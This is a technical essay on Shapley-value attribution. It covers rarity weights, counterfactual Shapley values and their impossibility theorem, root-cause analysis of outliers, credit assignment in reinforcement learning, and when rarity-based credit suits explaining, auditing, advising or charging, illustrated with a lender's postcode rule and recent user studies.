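With equal weights, every order is equally likely. A higher weight moves a player's joining time closer to 1. If w is a whole number, U^(1/w) has the same distribution as the largest of w independent draws of U. Suppose striking the match has a weight of 100 and oxygen has a weight of 1. Striking then has 100 of the 101 draws, so it joins last 100 times out of 101.

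For any positive weights, with a total of W, the chance that player i joins last is

∫ w(i) t^(w(i) − 1) × t^(W − w(i)) dt = w(i) / W

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The first factor is the density of player i joining at time t, and the second is the chance that everyone else has joined by then. If we divide the other players' times by t, they again have their original distributions, so the same argument applies to the second-to-last player, and so on. This matches Kalai and Samet's procedure, which builds each order from the end.

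With 20 features and a fixed baseline, each order takes 21 model runs, so 1,000 orders take 21,000 runs with or without weights. Evaluating every coalition on each row of a 100-row background distribution would raise the total to 2.1 million. Drawing one random row for each order keeps the total at 21,000, but the result is noisier.

Small shares need more samples to estimate precisely. Oxygen's share in the match example is about 1%, and estimating it from 1,000 orders gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, about a third of the share. For extremely large weights, a computer may round U^(1/w) to 1. Sorting the players by log(U)/w gives the same order without this problem.

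### The impossibility theorem

To use either the weights or the sampling method, the analyst must be able to find out what each coalition would have produced. This is the main obstacle for events in the world. Lee and colleagues, who developed counterfactual Shapley values, prove what they call an explanatory impossibility theorem: if every variable is either present or absent, and every combination sometimes occurs, then no amount of observational data provides any information about the counterfactual Shapley value of any feature.

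The proof considers a case in which all the features and the outcome are present, and constructs two worlds that would produce identical records.

- In the first world, hidden circumstances make the outcome in such cases depend entirely on one feature. Without that feature, the outcome disappears, whatever the other features are.
- In the second world, removing the feature alone makes no difference. Once any of the other features is absent, the feature actually prevents the outcome.

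The feature gets the highest possible credit in the first world and the lowest in the second. Records can't tell the worlds apart, because they show what happened in each case but not what would otherwise have happened in the same case. (The printed proof assigns some of the second world's probabilities incorrectly, but this is easy to repair.)

Even a randomized experiment may not reveal how much credit a choice gets. Lee and colleagues compare two worlds in which a trader either buys a stock or bets against it. In the first, the stock is equally likely to rise or fall, so either choice makes money half the time. In the second, the profit depends on a coin toss that has nothing to do with the trader. Randomly assigning the choice would show no average effect in either world. But in the first world, the opposite choice would have turned each gain into a loss. If the choice is the only feature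 in the explanation and the trader buys half the time, the choice gets a credit of 0.5 for a gain in the first world and 0 in the second.

The theorem's claim that data provide "no information" is slightly too strong, however. Lee and colleagues show that with a single cause, the counterfactual Shapley value is

φ = (1 − p) × PN

where p is the cause's prior and PN is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. Observational data can't determine PN, but they do provide p, so they limit the credit to at most 1 − p. A condition that holds 99.9% of the time can't get more than 0.001. The same limit applies with several features, as long as none of them influences another.

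We can estimate a cause's rarity from records, but not whether it made a difference, and its credit depends on both.

Experiments can narrow the range of PN. Let a be the rate of the outcome with the cause and b the rate without it. If nothing else affects both the cause and the outcome, PN is at least 1 − b/a and at most (1 − b)/a, and always between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the chance that they needed it is between 50% and 75%. If half of all patients take the drug, its credit is between 0.25 and 0.375. An unstruck match never lights, so PN for striking a match is exactly 1.

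For more complicated cases, Lee and colleagues train two neural networks that fit the data and an assumed causal diagram. They adjust one to minimize a feature's credit and the other to maximize it, then report the interval between the two results. The interval can be wrong if the diagram is wrong or if training misses the true extremes.

### Explaining a model or explaining the world

We can't rerun a forest fire without the lightning to see what would have happened. A prediction model is much easier to explain because we can run it as often as we like, changing one input while keeping the others the same, and see exactly what it would have predicted.

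The theorem doesn't apply to a deterministic model, because it assumes that every combination of features occurs both with and without the outcome, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same inputs. To compute SHAP values with the marginal average, an analyst needs only the model, a background sample and enough computing time.

This advantage disappears when the question goes beyond the model. Suppose the lender's applicant wants to know whether losing a job led to the missed payment and therefore to the rejection. Running the model shows how it uses the missed payment, but not why the applicant missed it. Methods that include the effects of one feature on another, such as do-SHAP, therefore need causal assumptions about the features even when the model is fully known.

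### Finding the causes of outliers

*Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for explaining unusual measurements, such as an extreme river flow. The method requires a causal graph and, for each variable, an equation that combines its direct causes with its own random disturbance. These disturbances are the players in the Shapley calculation, so if a fault spreads to other variables, the credit goes to the place where it started.

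The method scores an outlier by the negative logarithm of its tail probability, then uses Shapley values to divide this score among the disturbances. This is the log-probability game from the previous section, where the event is "a value at least this extreme".

Suppose only one web request in 10,000 is as slow as the one we want to explain. With logarithms to base 10, its score is 4. If we fix the database's disturbance at its actual value and let the network's vary as usual, one request in 10 would be at least this slow. The score falls to 1, so the database alone accounts for 3. If we fix the network's disturbance instead, one request in 100 would be at least this slow. The score falls to 2, so the network alone accounts for 2. Averaging over both orders gives the database 2.5 and the network 1.5.

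This way of measuring rarity works for continuous variables and doesn't depend on the units. But a one-in-10,000 event usually appears only about once in 10,000 records, so the fitted equations are least reliable at such extremes.

In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) raised this problem and proposed simpler methods for outliers with a single root cause. These methods compare how anomalous the individual variables are instead of using Shapley values, so they are faster and need less causal knowledge. However, they don't divide the credit among several causes.

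### Credit for an agent's actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Training it in a simulator largely removes two of the main obstacles. The agent's *policy* gives the exact probability of each action, so nobody has to estimate the priors, and the simulator can replay an episode with different actions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Mingxuan Li, Kai-Zhan Lee and Elias Bareinboim, uses both. The method selects some steps of a recorded episode and redraws the actions at those steps from a baseline policy. It then simulates the new episode, reusing the recorded chance events wherever the agent is in the same state and takes the same action. The value of the selected steps is the difference in total reward between the two episodes.

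Reusing chance events removes much of the noise. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's action adds 0 or 1 to the reward, while a coin toss adds 0 or 100. Detecting the action's effect by comparing separate episodes would take a very large sample. If both actions are compared using the same coin toss, the rewards always differ by exactly 1.

The method also saves time by using each simulated episode to update the credit of every step. The smallest and largest selections of steps have the most influence on Shapley values, so the method samples them more often than it would by picking each step with a probability of one half. For episodes of 100 steps, that approach would nearly always select around 50 steps. The method's formula selects exactly one step about 3.5% of the time and exactly 50 steps about 0.7% of the time.

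Li, Lee and Bareinboim combined these values with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared the result with ten other methods, including PPO alone. In their SkillLuck test, an agent makes a series of two-way choices over 100 steps. The first choice leads to either a skill branch, where the final choice determines the reward, or a luck branch, where a coin toss does. The choices in between have no effect. The best strategy is to choose the skill branch and then make the right final choice, which earns about twice as much on average as the luck branch.

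Each method had 50 training runs at each noise level. Without added noise, several other methods did at least as well as the new one. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method did best and ordinary PPO failed. Over a whole episode, the noise has a standard deviation of about 29, compared with a reward of about 1, so cancelling it is important.

The method doesn't fully separate skill from luck in a single episode. In a simplified version with only the first and last choices and no discounting, the baseline agent chooses at random, and the coin toss stays the same whenever the agent takes the luck branch. After a win on the skill branch, the first choice gets 0.125 and the last gets 0.375. After a win on the luck branch, the last choice correctly gets nothing, but the first gets 0.25, more than it did for the skilled win. The first choice's credit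 on the luck branch averages to zero only because it gets −0.25 after an unlucky loss.

The second test, Combinatorial Lock, requires between 5 and 25 correct actions in a row. Only the last earns a reward, and at any point the agent can instead take a shortcut that ends the episode with about half that reward. Every run started with one recorded example of the correct sequence. None of the ten other methods could reliably learn sequences of 15 steps. The new method could, but only when it also replayed the episodes with the most influential actions more often. It did worse on the longest sequences, because randomly redrawn actions rarely preserved the whole correct path.

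This comparison counts training episodes, not total computation. On the lock, the new method used fewer episodes than the other methods, but it simulated 16 alternative episodes for each real one, so it did not use fewer simulated steps overall. On SkillLuck, it simulated only one alternative for each real episode, which doubled the computation per episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

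A third experiment shows how much the baseline policy matters. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is random actions, all of these steps get fairly similar credit. When the baseline is a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, unlocking the door, and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

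All these environments are small, and the method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. Li, Lee and Bareinboim leave tests on standard video games and simulated robots to future work.

### Sampling many possible explanations

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method called probabilistic causal impact. In one example, a bank checks credit scores only for male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at her score. Her gender is the reason, yet Urbaniak and colleagues point out that SHAP tends to split responsibility about equally between gender and credit.

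Rarity can't correct this. The bank rejects anyone who has bad credit or is not male, so either feature is enough for rejection. As with the campfire, if the features are independent, SHAP gives both the same credit, however common each one is.

The new method holds some facts fixed while it changes others. For example, if Alice had been a man and had still not failed a credit check, she would have got the loan. The method tests many such cases, with different facts held fixed, and averages the results. Adding this step reverses the order of the scores, putting gender above credit.

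The average depends on two probability distributions that the analyst chooses. One covers alternative values, much like a background distribution. The other covers combinations of possible causes and facts to hold fixed, and can also reflect how ordinary the circumstances were. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone dropping a match near a petrol station. The person seems more responsible if the match lands beside a pump and starts a fire than if it lands far away and ignites a passing squirrel, which then runs to the pumps. Inverse-prior weights don't capture this difference, because dropping a match is equally rare in both cases.

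On a synthetic model, the method agreed with an established philosophical definition of causation in all ten checks. It also handled larger problems than an exact search could within a 60-minute limit. But sampling can miss a rare combination of facts that reveals a cause. Twenty facts that can each be held fixed or not give about a million combinations. If only one reveals the cause and all are equally likely to be sampled, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of finding it. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, sampling can take as much computation as checking every combination. In one of their benchmarks, searching only small combinations worked well because any larger combination containing one that revealed the cause also revealed it.

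The method also needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different conditions. Many models can fit the same data equally well, so using a flexible neural network doesn't remove the problem behind the impossibility theorem. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that remain plausible given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions, so the score is only as reliable as those assumptions, even with unlimited samples.

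## For which purposes is credit by rarity the right answer?

Suppose another lender, similar to the one in the previous section, uses a model that refuses a loan only if the applicant lives in certain postcodes and has a late payment on record. Of all applicants, 90% live in these postcodes and, independently, 5% have a late payment. Carla has both features, and the model refuses her. How much did her postcode contribute to the refusal?

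With a fixed baseline that has neither feature, the postcode and the late payment get 0.5 each. With all applicants as the background distribution, the formula for two necessary features gives the postcode 0.05 and the late payment 0.90. Other reference groups give yet other values:

| Carla compared with | Postcode | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant from elsewhere with a clean record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
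| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Applicants from the same postcodes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Late payers from elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same refusal. The second row suits someone who wonders why the lender refused Carla when it accepts most people. The last row suits Carla's brother, who also paid late but lives elsewhere and got his loan. An investigator looking for postcode discrimination also needs the comparison with the brother, but would have little reason to make it after seeing a score of 0.05.

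### Explaining an unusual case to a person

Credit by rarity is best justified here. Tim Miller's survey of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), treats abnormality as both a trigger for explanation and a criterion for choosing which causes to mention. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai, Zhang and colleagues give the example that people explaining a car accident mention an unexpected lane change but not that the car was doing 75 mph on a highway. Someone explaining to a bank clerk why Carla was refused would likewise mention the late payment and skip the postcode, which nearly every applicant shares.

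But this only works if the listener has the same population in mind. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that SHAP implicitly uses the model's average output as the alternative. That average may not match any possible case. In the loan example it is 0.045, but the output for any one applicant is either 1 (refused) or 0 (not refused).

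An experiment with 628 people suggests that the best comparison is with what the listener would have expected. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, with advice from an AI that was right 71.4% of the time. Some participants saw an explanation that only justified the AI's choice. Others saw one that compared that choice with the answer a layperson would probably have given, which the researchers predicted from earlier participants' choices.

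In a later test without AI, people who had seen the comparisons got 47% of the answers right, compared with 32% for people who had never had AI help, after adjusting for initial skill. The comparisons also taught people significantly more than the one-sided explanations did. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to work less well, but that difference was only marginally significant.

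The experiment compared whole answers, not SHAP baselines, so it supports the choice of background only indirectly. Still, if Carla knows that her brother got a loan despite paying late, an explanation based on the typical applicant won't address what puzzles her.

### Finding a fault

Engineers also look for what was unusual, but they usually want to exclude harmless differences first. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this by building each anomaly's background from the records most similar to it.

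Suppose a building uses 500 units of energy a day, plus 300 if it is freezing and 100 if someone leaves a loading door open. It freezes on 10% of days, and the door is open on 2%. For a freezing day with the door open, Shapley values computed with all days as the background credit 270 units to the cold and 98 to the door. If the background is only freezing days, the cold gets no credit and the door still gets 98, which is more useful to an engineer who already knows about the weather.

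However, similar records can share the fault. If the door was open on half of the freezing days in the background, its credit falls to 50, and if it was open on all of them, to zero. Weighting by rarity would also reduce the credit of a long-standing fault, because such a fault is common. The better baseline in that case is the system in similar conditions when it last worked.

Even with a good baseline, a high score only suggests where the fault may be. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checked SHAP by intervening directly on features inside a language model. The researchers had extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Most of the measured associations between attributions and causal effects were not significant after statistical correction. Agreement between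 SHAP and other attribution methods did not indicate that they agreed with the interventions. The attributions recovered sentiment that the researchers had inserted but could not locate what they had deleted, so SHAP may not help when the fault is a missing part. An engineer with access to the system should therefore use the scores to decide what to test first, then change the suspected component and check whether the problem goes away.

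### Auditing a rule

In a group of 1,000 applicants, 50 have a late payment. The lender refuses all 45 who live in the listed postcodes and none of the five who live elsewhere. Comparing these two groups reveals the rule immediately, but an auditor could easily miss it in the SHAP values. A common summary chart plots each feature's average absolute SHAP value over all applicants, which is 0.009 for the postcode and 0.086 for the late payment. The postcode's SHAP value for the five accepted late payers is −0.47, which would be more revealing, but the auditor would have to think of looking at them.

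The postcode gets so little credit because the rule covers so many people. If the list grew to include 99% of applicants, the postcode's credit for a refusal like Carla's would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. That drop makes sense when explaining why Carla stands out, but a discriminatory rule doesn't become more acceptable when it applies to more people. An auditor should hold the legitimate features constant and vary the suspect one, as in the last row of the first table.

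Kumar and colleagues describe another problem that arises when the analyst uses the conditional average and two features carry the same information. Suppose the lender adds the applicant's nearest branch as an input, and the branch always matches the postcode group. No decision changes, but the postcode's credit for Carla's refusal falls from 0.053 to 0.018. The branch also gets 0.018, so their combined credit is less than the postcode had before. Two audits of effectively the same model would therefore produce different figures.

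The marginal average requires the analyst to run the model on unrealistic cases, which a lender could exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones, so the resulting explanations look fair. The marginal average also can't show that postcodes are a proxy for ethnicity if the model doesn't use ethnicity directly, whereas the conditional average can if the auditor has data on ethnicity.

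Honest analysts can also get different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of variation: which coalitions the program samples, which background rows fill in the absent features, and randomness in training the model. Repeating the calculation with the same background shows how much the sampling matters, but changing the background changes the quantity the analyst is estimating.

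### Would lists of features serve auditors better?

Researchers in formal explainability use logic to find sets of features instead of scoring features. A *sufficient set* guarantees the decision if its features keep their actual values, whatever values the other features take. A *change set* can reverse the decision if its features take other values. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature stops it from working.

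| Applicant | Number per 1,000 | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode, late payment | 45 | Refused | Both features together | Either feature |
| Listed postcode, clean record | 855 | Accepted | Payment record | Payment record |
| Lives elsewhere, late payment | 5 | Accepted | Postcode | Postcode |
| Lives elsewhere, clean record | 95 | Accepted | Either feature | Both features together |

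The two lists determine each other. Every sufficient set must share at least one feature with every change set, since otherwise changing the features in the change set could reverse a decision that the sufficient set guarantees. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every change set, and the minimal change sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient set.

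The calculation uses no probabilities, so the lender can't hide the postcode's role by choosing a convenient population. Carla's row shows that changing either feature would have reversed the refusal. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much credit each feature deserves.

Lists can also prevent a misreading of SHAP values. Suppose another lender adds 1 percentage point to existing customers' interest rates. New customers pay 4 points extra if they rent their home and nothing extra if they own it. Half of all applicants are existing customers and, independently, half own their home. For an existing customer who owns her home, SHAP gives customer status a value of 0 and home ownership −0.5. Yet her customer status alone determines her 1-point surcharge, so she would pay the same if she rented.

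Her customer status has a SHAP value of zero because it raises her surcharge compared with new homeowners and lowers it compared with new renters, and the two effects cancel out in the average. The SHAP values are a defensible explanation of why she pays half a point less than the average applicant, but they are wrong about which rule the lender applied to her. The only minimal sufficient set, customer status, identifies that rule correctly.

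The lists have drawbacks too. Finding them can take a lot of computation for a large model, and a sufficient set with dozens of features is hard to read. The guarantee covers every possible combination of inputs, so a feature may appear on a list only because of a combination that never occurs in practice. The lists also don't measure how many people a rule affects. They still seem better than any single score for identifying the rule, if the auditor can compute them. The auditor should report them with the refusal rates of comparable groups, which here are 100% for late payers in the listed postcodes and 0% for late payers elsewhere.

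### Advising someone how to change the decision

Carla could get the loan by moving to another postcode. An adviser who used all applicants as the background probably wouldn't suggest this, because the postcode gets a credit of only 0.05. The late payment gets 0.90, but she can't undo it and may have to wait years for it to drop off her record.

How common a feature is doesn't determine how easily someone can change it, so the adviser can't use rarity weights to choose which changes to recommend. The adviser should instead start with the minimal change sets, remove any that involve features Carla can't alter, and sort the rest by how difficult they are for her.

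Choosing a desirable outcome as the baseline helps less than one might expect. When Carla is compared with an accepted applicant from elsewhere with a clean record, her two features each get half the credit, even though changing either one would be enough to get her the loan. Kumar and colleagues explain that this problem is general, because the Shapley value averages the effect of changing one feature with other effects.

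They also show that the sign of a SHAP value can mislead. Suppose a model gives a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone with an x of 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so their x has a SHAP value of 2. Since their above-average x seems to have helped, they might try to raise it further. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower their score.

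### Paying or charging contributors

Payment rules affect how people behave, so a rule must be judged partly by the behaviour it encourages. *Strategyproof Explainable AI* (Norman, 2022) considers a regulator that charges firms for the harm their pricing algorithms cause and uses Shapley values to divide the charge among the features responsible.

Suppose two firms each use a feature that would cost consumers 100 on its own, and the two features together also cost consumers 100. If both firms keep their features, each pays 50. If one drops out, the other pays 100. A firm whose feature is worth 40 to it has no reason to claim a higher value, because it could end up paying 50. A firm whose feature is worth 60 to it has no reason to claim less, because it might then lose a feature it would pay 50 to keep.

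Norman applies a theorem of Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker that no firm or group of firms can gain from misreporting under the Shapley value. Other rules also prevent such gains, but the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare in a broad class of them.

The theorem requires that the harm a feature adds never grows as other features join. Jointly necessary features violate this condition, since the first adds no harm and the second adds all of it. Suppose a harm of 100 occurs only if two firms both use their features, each worth 40 to its owner. With an equal split, each firm would pay 50, more than its feature is worth, but if one drops out, the other keeps its feature for free. Each can therefore gain by exaggerating its feature's value in the hope that the other drops out first. Norman argues that additive explanation methods satisfy the condition automatically, but this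 is true only if the harm itself is additive, in which case there is no joint harm to split. The theorem therefore doesn't support splitting the credit for a lit match equally.

It doesn't favour rarity weights either. In the first example, fixed unequal weights would also discourage misreporting, since a firm's charge still couldn't rise when another firm joined. But if the weights depended on how common a feature was, a firm could alter its charge by changing how often it used the feature. And as in the hospital example, rewarding rarity can mean paying someone less for turning up reliably. For contributors whose work is jointly necessary, it makes more sense to base payment on what would happen without them and what they could earn elsewhere.

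### Do the Shapley axioms match what people want?

Besides objecting to particular baselines, Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't naturally suit any of the three reasons for wanting explanations that Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas identified: respect for the person affected, advice on how to get a different result, and debate about whether a rule is justified. The axioms, they say, describe how to divide a total, which none of these reasons requires.

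Kumar and colleagues are particularly critical of additivity, which a well-known game theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Without additivity, a rule could divide the credit equally among all the features that matter, even in a simple linear model, where an equal split would be useless. They argue that Shapley values can be equally uninformative when a model isn't additive.

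Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Suppose two features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their values are 4 and 0.25. The product is 1, and each feature gets half the credit, because replacing either with values that average zero brings the expected product to zero. Yet a value at least as extreme as 4 occurs about once in 16,000 cases, while one at least as extreme as 0.25 occurs in 80% of cases. So even with a background distribution, SHAP doesn't always give more credit to the feature with the more unusual value.

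Someone who wanted to know which value was unusual would learn nothing from the scores, even if both features were equally necessary for the product to differ from zero, as defenders of the equal split usually argue.

Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent, yet relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. The studies count against the way people use SHAP more than against the axioms, but a method that experts often misread is a risky basis for an audit.

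One kind of reply accepts most of the criticism and blames unstated choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and trace common failures to choices such as the value function and the reference point. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

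This is a good answer to the complaint that Shapley explanations are ambiguous. If the lender had to state that it compared Carla with all applicants, an auditor would know to ask for a different comparison. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about purpose, because knowing exactly how the lender calculated the postcode's 0.05 wouldn't tell Carla that moving would get her the loan.

Other researchers have responded by changing the value function. For example, the counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues take more account of what happened in the particular case, and other methods choose a background that leads to a desired outcome. These changes can make the comparison more relevant to what someone wants to know, but the methods still average over coalitions, so they don't fully answer the objection about advice.

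### What have user studies found?

The most relevant recent experiment, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent features. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on subjects including credit, maternal health and card fraud. Participants saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and decided whether the case was a risk. Only the content of the explanations varied, not their layout.

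None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. With the marginal average, which is close to what many SHAP tools compute, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times the odds without an explanation (95% interval roughly 0.53 to 1.09). The data are compatible with either a moderate harm or a small benefit.

The versions differed more in how people felt about them. The table gives odds ratios for four of them, relative to the average explanation for clarity and to seeing no explanation for confidence.

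| How absent features get their values | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All set to zero | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| All set to their average | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Each drawn separately from the data | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Drawn from cases that match the present features | 1.23 | 1.58 |

People found the version that draws each feature separately from the data clearest, and it takes account of how common each value is. The all-zero baseline, which doesn't, was among the most confusing. But the baseline of average values also ignores frequencies and did about twice as well as the zeros, so these results don't show that people prefer credit by rarity. The all-zero baseline may have confused people because zero is a strange reference value for something like a person's age.

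The gains in confidence are more worrying, because people's decisions were no more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict clarity or confidence. People were less confident when explanations concentrated credit on fewer features, as rarity weights often would.

People's preferences may also conflict with what an auditor needs. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared several styles of explanation. Some participants, including five who were judging loan decisions, disliked explanations that mentioned demographic features such as gender, marriage or age, because they considered these irrelevant to the decision. If a lender's model uses such a feature, leaving it out of the explanation might please these participants but hide the problem from an auditor.

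No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested rarity weights directly. Lai and colleagues had earlier proposed relevance, abnormality and changeability as goals for selecting what to include in an explanation. But their two experiments, in which 118 and 161 participants judged the sentiment of reviews, tested only relevance.

Researchers could test the argument from purpose directly with Carla's refusal by keeping the lender's rule fixed, varying the share of applicants in the listed postcodes, and showing participants either equal or rarity-based credit. They could ask some participants why Carla stood out, some whether the lender discriminates by postcode, and others what Carla should do next. If the argument is right, rarity-based credit should help participants answer the first question and make them worse at answering the second when most applicants live in the listed postcodes.
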